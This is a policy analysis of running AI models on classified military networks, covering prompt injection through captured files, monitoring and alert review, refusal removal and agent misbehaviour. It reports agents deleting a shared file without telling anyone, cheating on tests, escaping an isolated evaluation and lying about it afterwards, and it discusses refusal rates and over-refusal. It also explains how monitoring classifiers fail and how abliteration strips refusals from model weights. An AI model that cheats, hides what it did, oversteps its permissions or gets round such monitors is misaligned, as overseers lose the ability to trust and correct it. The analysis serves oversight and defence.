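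An air gap helps in two ways. An air-gapped agent can't send what it finds to an outside address, even if an attacker directs it to. The attacker also can't see whether the trick worked and improve it. But intelligence agencies bring foreign emails, web pages and captured drives across the gap every day because adversaries wrote them. Instructions hidden in that material could make the agent leave a warehouse out of its report without any connection back to the attacker. Stolen information could also leave later, in a report that staff carry to a less classified network or share with an ally whose security is worse.

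Gemini on GenAI.mil can draw on Google Search, so anyone could try to trick it by publishing a web page for it to find. The portal holds nothing classified, though, and a successful trick could do less harm if the portal's agents can't act in other software.

Agencies can reduce the damage without relying on the model to detect the trick. One model, with no tools, could read the captured files and fill in a form with dates, places and quantities. A second model, with tools, would receive only the form. A person could also approve each email before it goes out. The summary would still have omitted the warehouse under either measure, so for important work someone still has to read some of the original files.

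### Using AI to decide what is secret

Nearly all of these controls depend on correct labels. If an official gives a document too low a classification, a permission check that works as designed will still release it to people who shouldn't see it.

The Pentagon now also plans to use AI for the labelling. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that a small trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, meaning the first decision that a piece of information is secret, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Specially designated officials have always made those decisions. DefenseScoop's description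 of the order leaves unclear whether these officials would still make each decision and record it in ACME, or approve what the software proposes. By late November the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

There is a good case for trying to automate classification labels. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of classifying officials working with outdated programs, frequent errors and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both labels that are too high, which can keep information from allies who need it, and labels that are too low, which can expose a plan to an enemy. He thinks most of the information isn't sensitive enough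 for a wrong label to matter much.

But software can also make mistakes faster. If ACME mislabelled 1% of the backlog, that would be 1.4 million pages, and if a tenth of those labels were too low, 140,000 pages would have less protection than they need. A tired official's mistakes are scattered, but a model that misunderstands one kind of document will probably mislabel every document of that kind. Wallin also warned that an adversary can piece together a secret from separately declassified fragments, and faster declassification would supply more fragments. A system that judges each page by itself couldn't detect this risk. The Pentagon didn't immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use.

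Wallin also questioned how short the trial seemed, with good reason. If the software makes a dangerous mistake on one page in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 pages has about a 61% chance of finding none.

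## Monitoring and updating a model its developer cannot see

Even if an agency tests a model carefully, some faults will appear only once thousands of people are using it. The developer of a public chatbot usually finds these faults because every prompt passes through computers it controls. On a classified network, someone else has to find them, and the developer may never hear about them.

### How a developer watches a public service

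Most monitoring is automatic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, describes several kinds of detector. The simplest is a second language model that engineers prompt to flag harmful text. A classifier trained for this task usually costs less to run and can check an answer while the main model is still generating it. A probe, which costs even less, is a small program that checks the main model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) for patterns that tend to accompany harmful content or deception.

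When a detector raises an alert, software can block the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Developers can also ban the account and, in severe cases, go to the police. Logs matter because a detector that checks one prompt at a time will miss a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts.

Suppose a user discovers that a model will explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium if he asks for the explanation as a scene in a play. The classifier misses his first attempts. Then a reviewer notices one, searches the logs for similar scripts and finds eleven other accounts using the same trick. The developer bans the accounts, adds the scripts to the classifier's training examples and deploys the improved classifier within days, without changing the main model. Almost every step in this response depends on the developer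 having the logs.

### What remains on a classified network

Anthropic can do very little of this monitoring and updating for Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see the prompts or the monitor's risk scores, or change the installed model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case in Washington, adds that the company can't access or operate any classifiers or probes where the model is installed.

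| Task | Public service | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and logs | The developer can | Anthropic can't | Not stated |
| Scoring prompts for risk | The developer's classifiers | A monitor whose scores Anthropic can't see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs |
| Blocking an answer | The developer's software can | The monitor can't | Not stated |
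| Banning a user | The developer can | Only the Pentagon or its contractors could | Not stated |
| Improving a filter | Hours or days | Anthropic can't | OpenAI updates its classifiers |
| Changing the model | When the developer is ready | A whole new model, after the Pentagon tests and approves it | Not stated |

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a March memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In a later declaration he listed ways that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and mentioned its cleared engineers. Anthropic replied that these engineers could reach an installed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision. By the summer the government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. The Pentagon had audited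 its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended changes, and it didn't tell the California court that it had found any.

Nearly all the technical evidence came from Anthropic, which had an obvious motive to stress that it was powerless. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarized the company's position as a claim that it had no "kill switch". But the government controlled the machines and had just as strong a motive to find a hidden connection.

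A developer that can't see the logs can still ask how its model is being used, but the government may distrust it for asking. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The government later cited the conversation as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. The court record doesn't show what the executive was worried about. If officials treat such questions as a sign of hostility, developers will probably ask fewer.

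### A model that stays the same

Michael's memorandum also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But the weights of an installed model don't change, so one analyst's chats don't affect the answers a colleague gets later, unless other software saves those chats and feeds them back to the model.

A model's answers can get worse even if the model stays the same. Its built-in knowledge stops at the date of its training, so a year later it may name the wrong defence minister. The documents the software retrieves also change, and the model might make mistakes with a new report format even if it handled the old one well. An agency should therefore repeat some of its original tests every few months.

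A large advantage of a static model is that a hacker who broke into Anthropic couldn't sabotage Claude on a military network through the company, because Anthropic has no access to it there. The disadvantage is that any flaw remains until someone replaces the model.

The developer still influences the classified copy through what it builds in before delivery. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave weight to this, writing that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The developer can also influence the model through new versions. In April the same court had noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for "regular updates" and asked both sides how the company could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit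 Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Anthropic responded that it can't install an update unless both the government and the cloud provider approve it, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), an unofficial repost of a WIRED article. The Pentagon said it was also working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leaders couldn't make changes unilaterally. It may have doubted Anthropic's account, or simply wanted an additional safeguard.

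### OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI describes much closer involvement with its installed models. It runs its own classifiers, and it says the cleared safety researchers it keeps "in the loop" will help improve the systems over time.

If this works as described, OpenAI can fix some problems much faster than Anthropic could. Its engineers could train a classifier to detect the bacterium-in-a-play trick without replacing the model. Its researchers could also notice patterns that Pentagon staff might miss, such as a model that invents sources whenever a question includes a map reference.

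No public information shows how the arrangement works in practice. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many researchers have clearances, whether they can read whole conversations or only alerts, or whether the classifiers have caught anything. "In the loop" could mean that a researcher reviews alerts every day or attends a meeting every quarter. It can't mean that a person reads everything, since reading a million prompts at ten seconds each would take about 350 people a full working day.

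Clearances also limit whom the researchers can tell. A researcher who finds that an intelligence unit is tracking Americans has probably learned something classified, and can't repeat it to a manager unless the manager has the right clearance and a need to know. Executives deciding whether to end the contract over a breach might have to rely on a colleague who can tell them only that something is wrong. The contract could solve this by naming two or three senior people at OpenAI, and an official outside the unit concerned, who are entitled to hear the details.

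Anthropic's point about its own engineers also applies to OpenAI's staff. The Pentagon grants them access and can presumably withdraw it, so they are less independent than they would be at OpenAI's own offices.

There is also a case for keeping developers out altogether. A log of every question an agency's analysts ask would show a foreign spy what the agency knows and what it is trying to find out. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that strict access controls without detailed monitoring might suit users who handle classified information. That would protect the secrets, but access controls don't prevent misuse by authorised users. Keeping the logs inside the classified network and letting only a few people search them seems a better compromise.

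### The arithmetic of alerts

False alarms are as much a problem for reviewers as for users whose prompts a filter blocks. Suppose a network handles 1,000,000 prompts a day, 10 of which are misuse, and a detector catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. These numbers are made up but not especially pessimistic.

The detector raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alert in 1,100 is real. If a reviewer can check 200 alerts a day, the agency needs 50 reviewers, all with high clearances, and each has less than two and a half minutes per alert. On average, a reviewer will see a real case once every five or six working days, after about a thousand false alarms, and could easily dismiss it.

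A second filter that keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones would leave about 8 true and 100 false alerts a day. Roughly one alert in 13 would then be real, and five reviewers could spend twenty minutes on each alert. But about 2 of the 10 daily misuses would escape, instead of 1.

| Stage | Misuse found | False alerts | Reviewers needed at 200 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
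| No filter | 10, if people read everything perfectly | 999,990 | 5,000 |
| First detector | 9 | About 10,000 | About 50 |
| Second filter | About 8 | About 100 | 1 |

This assumes that the two filters make different mistakes. If both assess the same prompt in the same way, a phrase that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in the other. If the second filter kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, the agency would still have 2,000 to review. The second filter should therefore use different information, such as the user's job or the rest of the conversation.

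Engineers could instead make the first detector less sensitive. If it flagged only 0.1% of innocent prompts, there would be about 1,000 false alerts and five reviewers could handle them. But if the change also cut the detection rate to 60%, 4 misuses a day would get through.

Reading a random sample of prompts is a poor way to find rare misuse. If one prompt in 100,000 is a misuse, a team that reads 2,000 a day would expect to see one every 50 days. Sampling is much better at finding common problems. If the model gets one date in a hundred wrong, the team will notice within hours.

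### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

A classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, shows how easily a good test score can mislead. It is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations and medicine. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in a form the company could receive. Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It labelled 96.2% of them correctly, caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms.

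The 96.2% figure is almost no help in predicting how the classifier would do on real traffic. On the imaginary network above, only 10 prompts in a million are misuse, so a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.999% of the time.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, the test was also very unlike normal use. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. These mistakes made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful. That is a sensible way to measure how much misuse a classifier catches, but it leaves few innocent prompts on which to measure false alarms. If the test had 400 prompts, only about 108 were innocent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent prompts would raise 10,000 false alarms a day on a million innocent prompts, but it would still have about a one-in-three chance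 of flagging none of those 108.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of its real traffic, events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, in which software summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The two-stage approach seems to work in practice, although Anthropic didn't publish the number of false alarms before or after the second step.

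Anthropic also had some of its own testers send Claude dangerous prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier caught them. An agency could copy this by having a few trusted people plant fake misuse on the classified network, which would help it tell whether a month with few reports reflected good behaviour or poor detection. If they planted 20 cases in a month and the reviewers reported 12, the agency could roughly estimate how much real misuse it was missing.

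A nuclear classifier tuned on the public's prompts would work poorly at Los Alamos, where questions about plutonium are routine. Adjusting it would require examples of the laboratory's real work, which Anthropic's ordinary staff can't see. The partnership with the NNSA suggests a way around this. The agency could write artificial prompts that resemble its staff's real questions but contain no secrets, and Anthropic could tune the classifier on those.

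### Who should review the alerts?

Four groups could plausibly do the job, and none of them is strong on independence, skill and access all at once.

| Reviewer | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's security staff | Low, since they may report to the same leaders as the users | Know the work and the rules, but perhaps not how models fail | Widest, within need to know |
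| The host's cleared staff | Limited, since the agency is their customer | Know the system, but less about the mission | Can run the machines, though encryption may hide the content |
| The developer's cleared staff | Some, but the agency controls their access | Best at spotting tricks and model faults, weaker on military law | Whatever the agency and contract allow |
| An inspector general's staff | Highest | Good investigators who may need technical help | Broad, but usually after the event |

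Hosts already do some of this monitoring on commercial services. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and authorised Microsoft employees review flagged content when the automatic system gives an uncertain result, according to the Frontier Model Forum. On a classified network, the host's staff would need clearances and the agency's permission to read the content.

The right reviewer depends on who is misusing the model. If a clerk uses it to look up a former girlfriend's address, the agency has good reason to catch him, and its own security staff are the obvious reviewers. If a general orders a search that the contract forbids, a reviewer under his command is badly placed to object, and may not even count the search as misuse because the order came through the proper channels.

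The agency's security staff should probably review alerts first, since they can tell a strange request from a routine one and someone has to get through the volume. But their decisions shouldn't be final. An inspector could reread a random 5% of the alerts they dismiss, only about five a day after the second filter, plus every alert that involves Americans' personal data or an order from a senior officer. Cleared developer staff would be most useful for reviewing alerts in which the user did nothing wrong and the model behaved oddly.

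### Getting a fix across the gap

Far more people use and attack the public version of a model than the classified one, so a flaw in both will usually show up first in the public version. If a researcher tells Anthropic that Claude obeys instructions hidden in a document's footnotes, the company can change a filter on its public service almost at once, but it has to work through several more steps to protect classified users.

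Engineers first need to test their own copy of whichever version the Pentagon is running, because Anthropic trains Claude Gov differently and the classified version may not have the same flaw. If it does, they have to warn the host and the agency, who decide what to do until the flaw is fixed. A lasting fix requires a new model and another round of testing and approval. Any probes will generally need retraining too, because a probe that works on one model's activations may not work on another's.

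The agency has several stopgaps that don't require a new model. It could strip footnotes from documents before the model receives them, stop agents from sending email, warn users, or return to an older version if the host has kept one. Somebody must have the authority to take these steps at any hour. Anthropic can't turn Claude off, so the agency should decide in advance which official can and how staff will work without it.

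Bad answers accumulate while a network waits for a corrected model. If a flaw spoils one answer in 10,000, a network with a million prompts a day will produce 100 bad answers daily. A public service with the same traffic that is repaired in two days will produce about 200. If the classified network has to wait 90 days for a replacement, its users will get about 9,000. A 90-day wait is plausible, given that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it joined the Pentagon's unclassified portal.

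A flaw that an enemy can exploit becomes more dangerous to the classified copy once the public version is fixed, because researchers often then publish the trick. A foreign intelligence service could read about the footnote trick, guess that the classified copy is months behind, and plant footnotes in documents that it expects American analysts to collect. Before agreeing to publication, developers should ask whether a classified customer is still exposed.

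Rushing an update is risky, because a new model may correct the old one's errors with footnotes but misread a table that the old one handled correctly. The Pentagon also has good reason to inspect any change that a supplier makes to a system used in war. A sensible compromise would be to approve small changes to filters within a day or two, after a short standard test, and keep the full approval process for new models.

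Reports also have to go from users back to the developer. When a classified user finds a fault, the prompt that caused it is often secret, so engineers without a clearance can't read it. They may hear only that the model "got the summary wrong", which is almost useless to them. Somebody with a clearance needs to reproduce the fault with invented material. For example, they could report that the model swaps the columns whenever a table has more than 40 rows, and attach a made-up table of fruit prices. That would help an engineer investigate the fault without revealing anything secret.

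Some faults will disappear when an example is rewritten this way. If the model fails only on one type of intercepted message, it may handle the fruit prices perfectly, and a cleared engineer will have to examine the original inside the network. OpenAI's arrangement should make that easier. In March, OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and military users, which would be a natural place to share such reports. OpenAI said the group would discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security, but didn't mention faults in installed models.

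## What can go wrong when safeguards are reduced

Fewer refusals and looser filters help staff with legitimate questions, but they also make four harms more likely. An authorised user may misuse the model, staff may trust a wrong answer, the model may go beyond its instructions, or a spy may steal a copy with few restrictions. Clearances, logs, military discipline and human approval also protect against harm, so how much risk comes from removing one of the model's own safeguards depends on whether something else would stop the same harm.

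### Misuse by an authorised user

A model makes misuse easier mainly because the user no longer needs other people's help. Suppose a colonel wants to know which of his staff has been talking to a journalist. Without a model, he has to ask one person for the phone records and another to compare them with everyone's calendars, and either might object or report him. If a model can read both, he only has to type one request. The model's refusal could then provide the check that a colleague's objection might have provided.

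The best evidence that people with security clearances abuse their access predates chatbots. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, several of them to check on partners or former partners. An audit caught one man four days after he looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses. Another had monitored foreign women's phones for about five years before a woman he was seeing became suspicious. Twelve cases in a decade is few for such a large agency, which supports the argument that clearances and discipline work, but the count includes only the cases that someone discovered.

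Public models are now fairly hard to trick into helping with the worst kinds of misuse. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its tests, a single jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried 50 jailbreaks on GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of getting an answer, but would probably also leave dozens of refused prompts in the log.

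Refusals slow down the people who misuse a network and also help the people who monitor it. If the model answers the first time, the log contains only one exchange, which may look like ordinary work. Less is lost by reducing safeguards on surveillance requests, which the model might have answered anyway.

If a colonel misuses an AI model for surveillance, the people whose records he searches are unlikely to complain because they will never learn of it. On a secret network, the first sign of misuse might be that he transfers a sergeant without giving a reason, and outsiders would see even less.

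Pentagon users are much easier to hold to account than the public, because the network can record what they do and they risk losing their careers or going to prison for misuse. That should deter most people from misusing a model on their own initiative, but it does less to prevent misuse that a senior officer has ordered. If the people who read the logs also work for that officer, the model's training to refuse may be the only obstacle the officer can't remove with an order.

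### Wrong answers that people trust

Overreliance means trusting a model further than its abilities justify. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that fluent, persuasive language makes the problem worse. Refusals rarely prevent factual errors, but when a model refuses a task, a person has to do it. Removing refusals therefore extends the model's use to work such as targeting, where its mistakes do the most harm.

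There is little experimental evidence about soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. The study compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

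In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

This result supports the view that military training protects against overreliance, although the experiment can't prove that training caused the difference. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% when testing was still under way). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was real, but it could be dangerous if officials vouch for a model whose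 test results few people have seen.

The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate distrust. The number of trials suggests that the researchers counted nearly every easy round with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. If so, cadets kept their first answer in almost nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, and that answer was probably already right in most of those rounds.

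Distrust of a system's output can kill people. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

Reviewing a model's advice is probably harder in real intelligence work than in this experiment. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer with a ranked list of targets sees the model's ranking first. The cadets also received a one-word recommendation rather than a paragraph of confident reasoning. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors from over-relying on a system when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so a reviewer may read less carefully after a long run of good answers.

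The experiment also did not cover errors of omission, where the system fails to raise an alert and the user does nothing. These errors could matter more in intelligence. If a model summarises 200 intercepted messages and leaves out the one that mentions an attack, the summary contains no false statement for the analyst to notice.

The most useful safeguard here is probably the one used in the experiment, where the analyst writes down a judgment before seeing the model's. A crew under missile attack has no time for this, but someone preparing a list of targets for next week does. Making one person answerable for the decision also helps, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface.

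On a secret network, a wrong answer could spread before anyone notices it. One analyst might put it in a report, a second might quote that report, and a third might mistake the two for independent sources. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, puts a standard notice on products made with AI. The notice should make such errors easier to trace if people copy it along with the claim.

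Tracing an error after an air strike is hard. In February 2024 American forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described.

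The software recognised objects in images and wasn't a chatbot, and no public evidence shows that it picked the wrong target. But if the military can't tell whether it used AI in a strike, it can't count the mistakes that AI causes. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says that, in those assessments, the military hasn't examined the technology used in choosing the target.

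### What is known about Venezuela and Iran

In 2026, reporters linked Claude to two American operations. The table separates what officials had confirmed from what the press had reported by the first weeks of the war with Iran.

| Operation | Confirmed by officials | Reported from unnamed sources | Harm traced to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, January | No AI system named | The military used Claude, for unknown tasks | None reported |
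| Air campaign against Iran, from late February | AI tools sorted data, and people made the final decisions | Claude, inside Maven, helped to find and rank targets | None established, though the bombing killed many people |

The official evidence on Iran comes mainly from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. He said advanced AI tools cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. According to DefenseScoop, he didn't identify a specific system.

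The Washington Post, in a story reprinted by The News, reported that Claude was embedded in Maven. It cited three people familiar with Maven who said the system was helping to provide and prioritise targets in real time. Another report, carried by Jewish World Review, cited unnamed people who called Claude central to the operations. These accounts and the Wall Street Journal's agree well enough that Claude's use in Iran is very likely, but many later articles only repeat them and add no evidence.

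Claude's role is much less clear. The Post reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, but The Decoder, summarising the reports, wrote that Claude helped generate about 1,000 prioritised targets on the first day. Under the Post's account, Claude might only have summarised intelligence about places that officers had chosen months earlier, whereas under The Decoder's it helped choose the targets. Neither account gives the number of suggestions that officers rejected, which would be the best sign of how closely they were checking.

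The evidence on Venezuela is thinner. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026), a note offering experts to journalists, states that the military used Claude in the raid but does not specify how. "Used" could mean anything from translating a document to planning a route into the compound.

Airwars wrote on 10 March that, according to the authorities, the attacks had killed more than 1,200 people in Iran. That figure covers the whole campaign and doesn't show whether AI raised or lowered the toll. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, told the Guardian that AI recommends targets faster in some ways than "the speed of thought", and told Fortune (2026) that it had greatly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. His concern is reasonable, but he was describing a risk and hadn't found a mistaken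 strike.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of rigour, and explains that it lets people check the labels that other AI systems put on images. Maven may well do so, since gathering scattered reports on one screen leaves officers more time to think about them. But the ability to check labels doesn't show how often officers use it.

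Neither operation is strong evidence of what happens when safeguards are removed, because Anthropic's two bans still applied and no report suggests that Claude fired a weapon without human approval. The Iran operation is evidence of how the military uses a model that still has some limits, and of how little the public can learn about the results.

### Side effects of making a model refuse less

People who want fewer refusals point out that a refusal can also lead to deaths. A soldier who finds a strange device by the road and asks how it might be triggered can't wait for a developer to fix the model. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this problem. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

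Army veterans wrote 221 legitimate questions that they thought a model might treat as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4.2% of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 39.2%. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7%, the most of the 31 public models tested. Since the veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, refusal rates for everyday military work must be much lower. Even so, a model that refuses 19 out of 20 such questions would be nearly useless to a bomb disposal team.

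The researchers then removed refusals from their own model, which has about 20 billion weights and is based on one that OpenAI published. They used abliteration, which edits the weights directly without retraining. Software runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages its activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, **r**, that tends to accompany refusal. The software then removes this direction from the matrices that write to the model's internal state, replacing each matrix W with W − **rr**ᵀW if **r** has length one. It adjusts the strength of the edit from layer to layer. After the edit, the model can no longer easily produce the signal that used to lead to a refusal.

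The table shows changes from the original model's scores at three strengths of edit. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Military tasks, average | General tests, average | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | – | – | – |
| Moderate edit | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| Strong edit | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
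| Strongest edit | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

After the moderate edit, the model answered 23 times as many of the difficult questions and scored 2% lower on military tasks. But its score for avoiding falsehoods fell by 13%, which may matter more to an intelligence analyst than these averages.

The losses were also uneven. After the strong edit, the model did as well as before on school arithmetic, but its score on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 24%, so a tester who tried only arithmetic would have approved the model. FitzGerald and colleagues read the new mistakes and found no clear pattern. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often, so a user would have had no warning.

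These results come from a small model and a crude method. Anthropic and OpenAI can retrain their models far more carefully, and may be able to reduce refusals with little or no loss of accuracy. FitzGerald and colleagues regard abliteration as a stopgap and would rather train a military model without the refusals from the start. They favour dropping only the behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission and keeping others, such as protections for personal information.

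The experiment measured whether the edited model answered questions and got them right, but not whether it became more likely to deceive its users or break rules while working as an agent. Training a model on one behaviour can affect others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that research published by Anthropic in August showed that models which learned to cheat during training went on to worse misbehaviour. Learning to cheat is very different from learning to answer questions about explosives, so this is only weak evidence that changing a model's refusals might also affect its other behaviour. An agency that makes such a change should still repeat all its tests, including those on subjects that seem unrelated.

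### A model that goes beyond its instructions

An agent can do damage even when its user means no harm. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and some agents learn to get the reward by a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

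Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gray Swan tested the public models, not the versions on classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI all supply the Pentagon, but their government versions may have different training and instructions, which could make them cheat more or less often.

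The differences are too large to be due to chance, although the individual figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. At these rates, if an office gave an agent 1,000 tasks a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 8 of them, Gemini 4 Neon on 80 and Grok 4.7 on 509. Real rates should be lower on tasks that offer no easy shortcut.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also found cheating in all its capability evaluations, according to its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI counts as cheating any step that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. On hacking exercises, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of the same number, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of the models didn't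 admit it when asked afterwards. An agency therefore can't rely on asking an agent what it did, and needs a separate record of the agent's actions.

AI agents have also acted against their users' clear intentions outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a non-profit that evaluates AI, lists 44 such cases, 25 of which involved some deception. The list can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated evaluation and attacked an outside company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that after another incident, AISI's researchers weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. That uncertainty would be a problem for a military, which rehearses with simulated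 attacks and may use the same software for real ones.

On a secret network, an agent's unfinished work could easily be mistaken for finished work. Suppose an office tells an agent to clear a backlog of 5,000 satellite images by morning. The agent examines 2,000 and marks the rest as containing nothing of interest. The backlog appears to be cleared, so nobody checks the other 3,000 images. If one of them showed a new missile site, the office might learn of it only when the missiles moved, and would probably blame the satellite or the analyst.

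Tight permissions are the most dependable safeguard. An agent that can't delete files won't delete another team's, however it was trained. An air gap keeps an agent from reaching outside companies, backups make deletions reversible, and a person can approve any step that is hard to undo. These measures would have prevented much of the damage in the public incidents. They would do little in the satellite image case, because marking images as reviewed was part of the agent's job. The office would have to recheck a sample of the agent's work to address that problem.

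An agent that reaches a locked database should stop and ask for permission, but an agency that counts only unfinished tasks can't tell this pause from an unnecessary refusal. If the agency demands "minimal refusal rates", as the Pentagon did in its negotiations with OpenAI, and the developer trains the model to stop less often, the model may learn to look for a way around the lock. The agency should count these pauses separately and exclude them from any target for reducing refusals.

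### Theft of a less restricted model

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The copy includes only the safeguards trained into the model, and a government version may have fewer of these than the public version.

No theft of a frontier model from a classified network appears to have become public, so the evidence is indirect. Edward Snowden took a huge number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013, which showed that a cleared insider can carry data out of a classified network.

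In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers turned off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of such a model could run it continuously, and the developer could neither see the attacks nor close the account.

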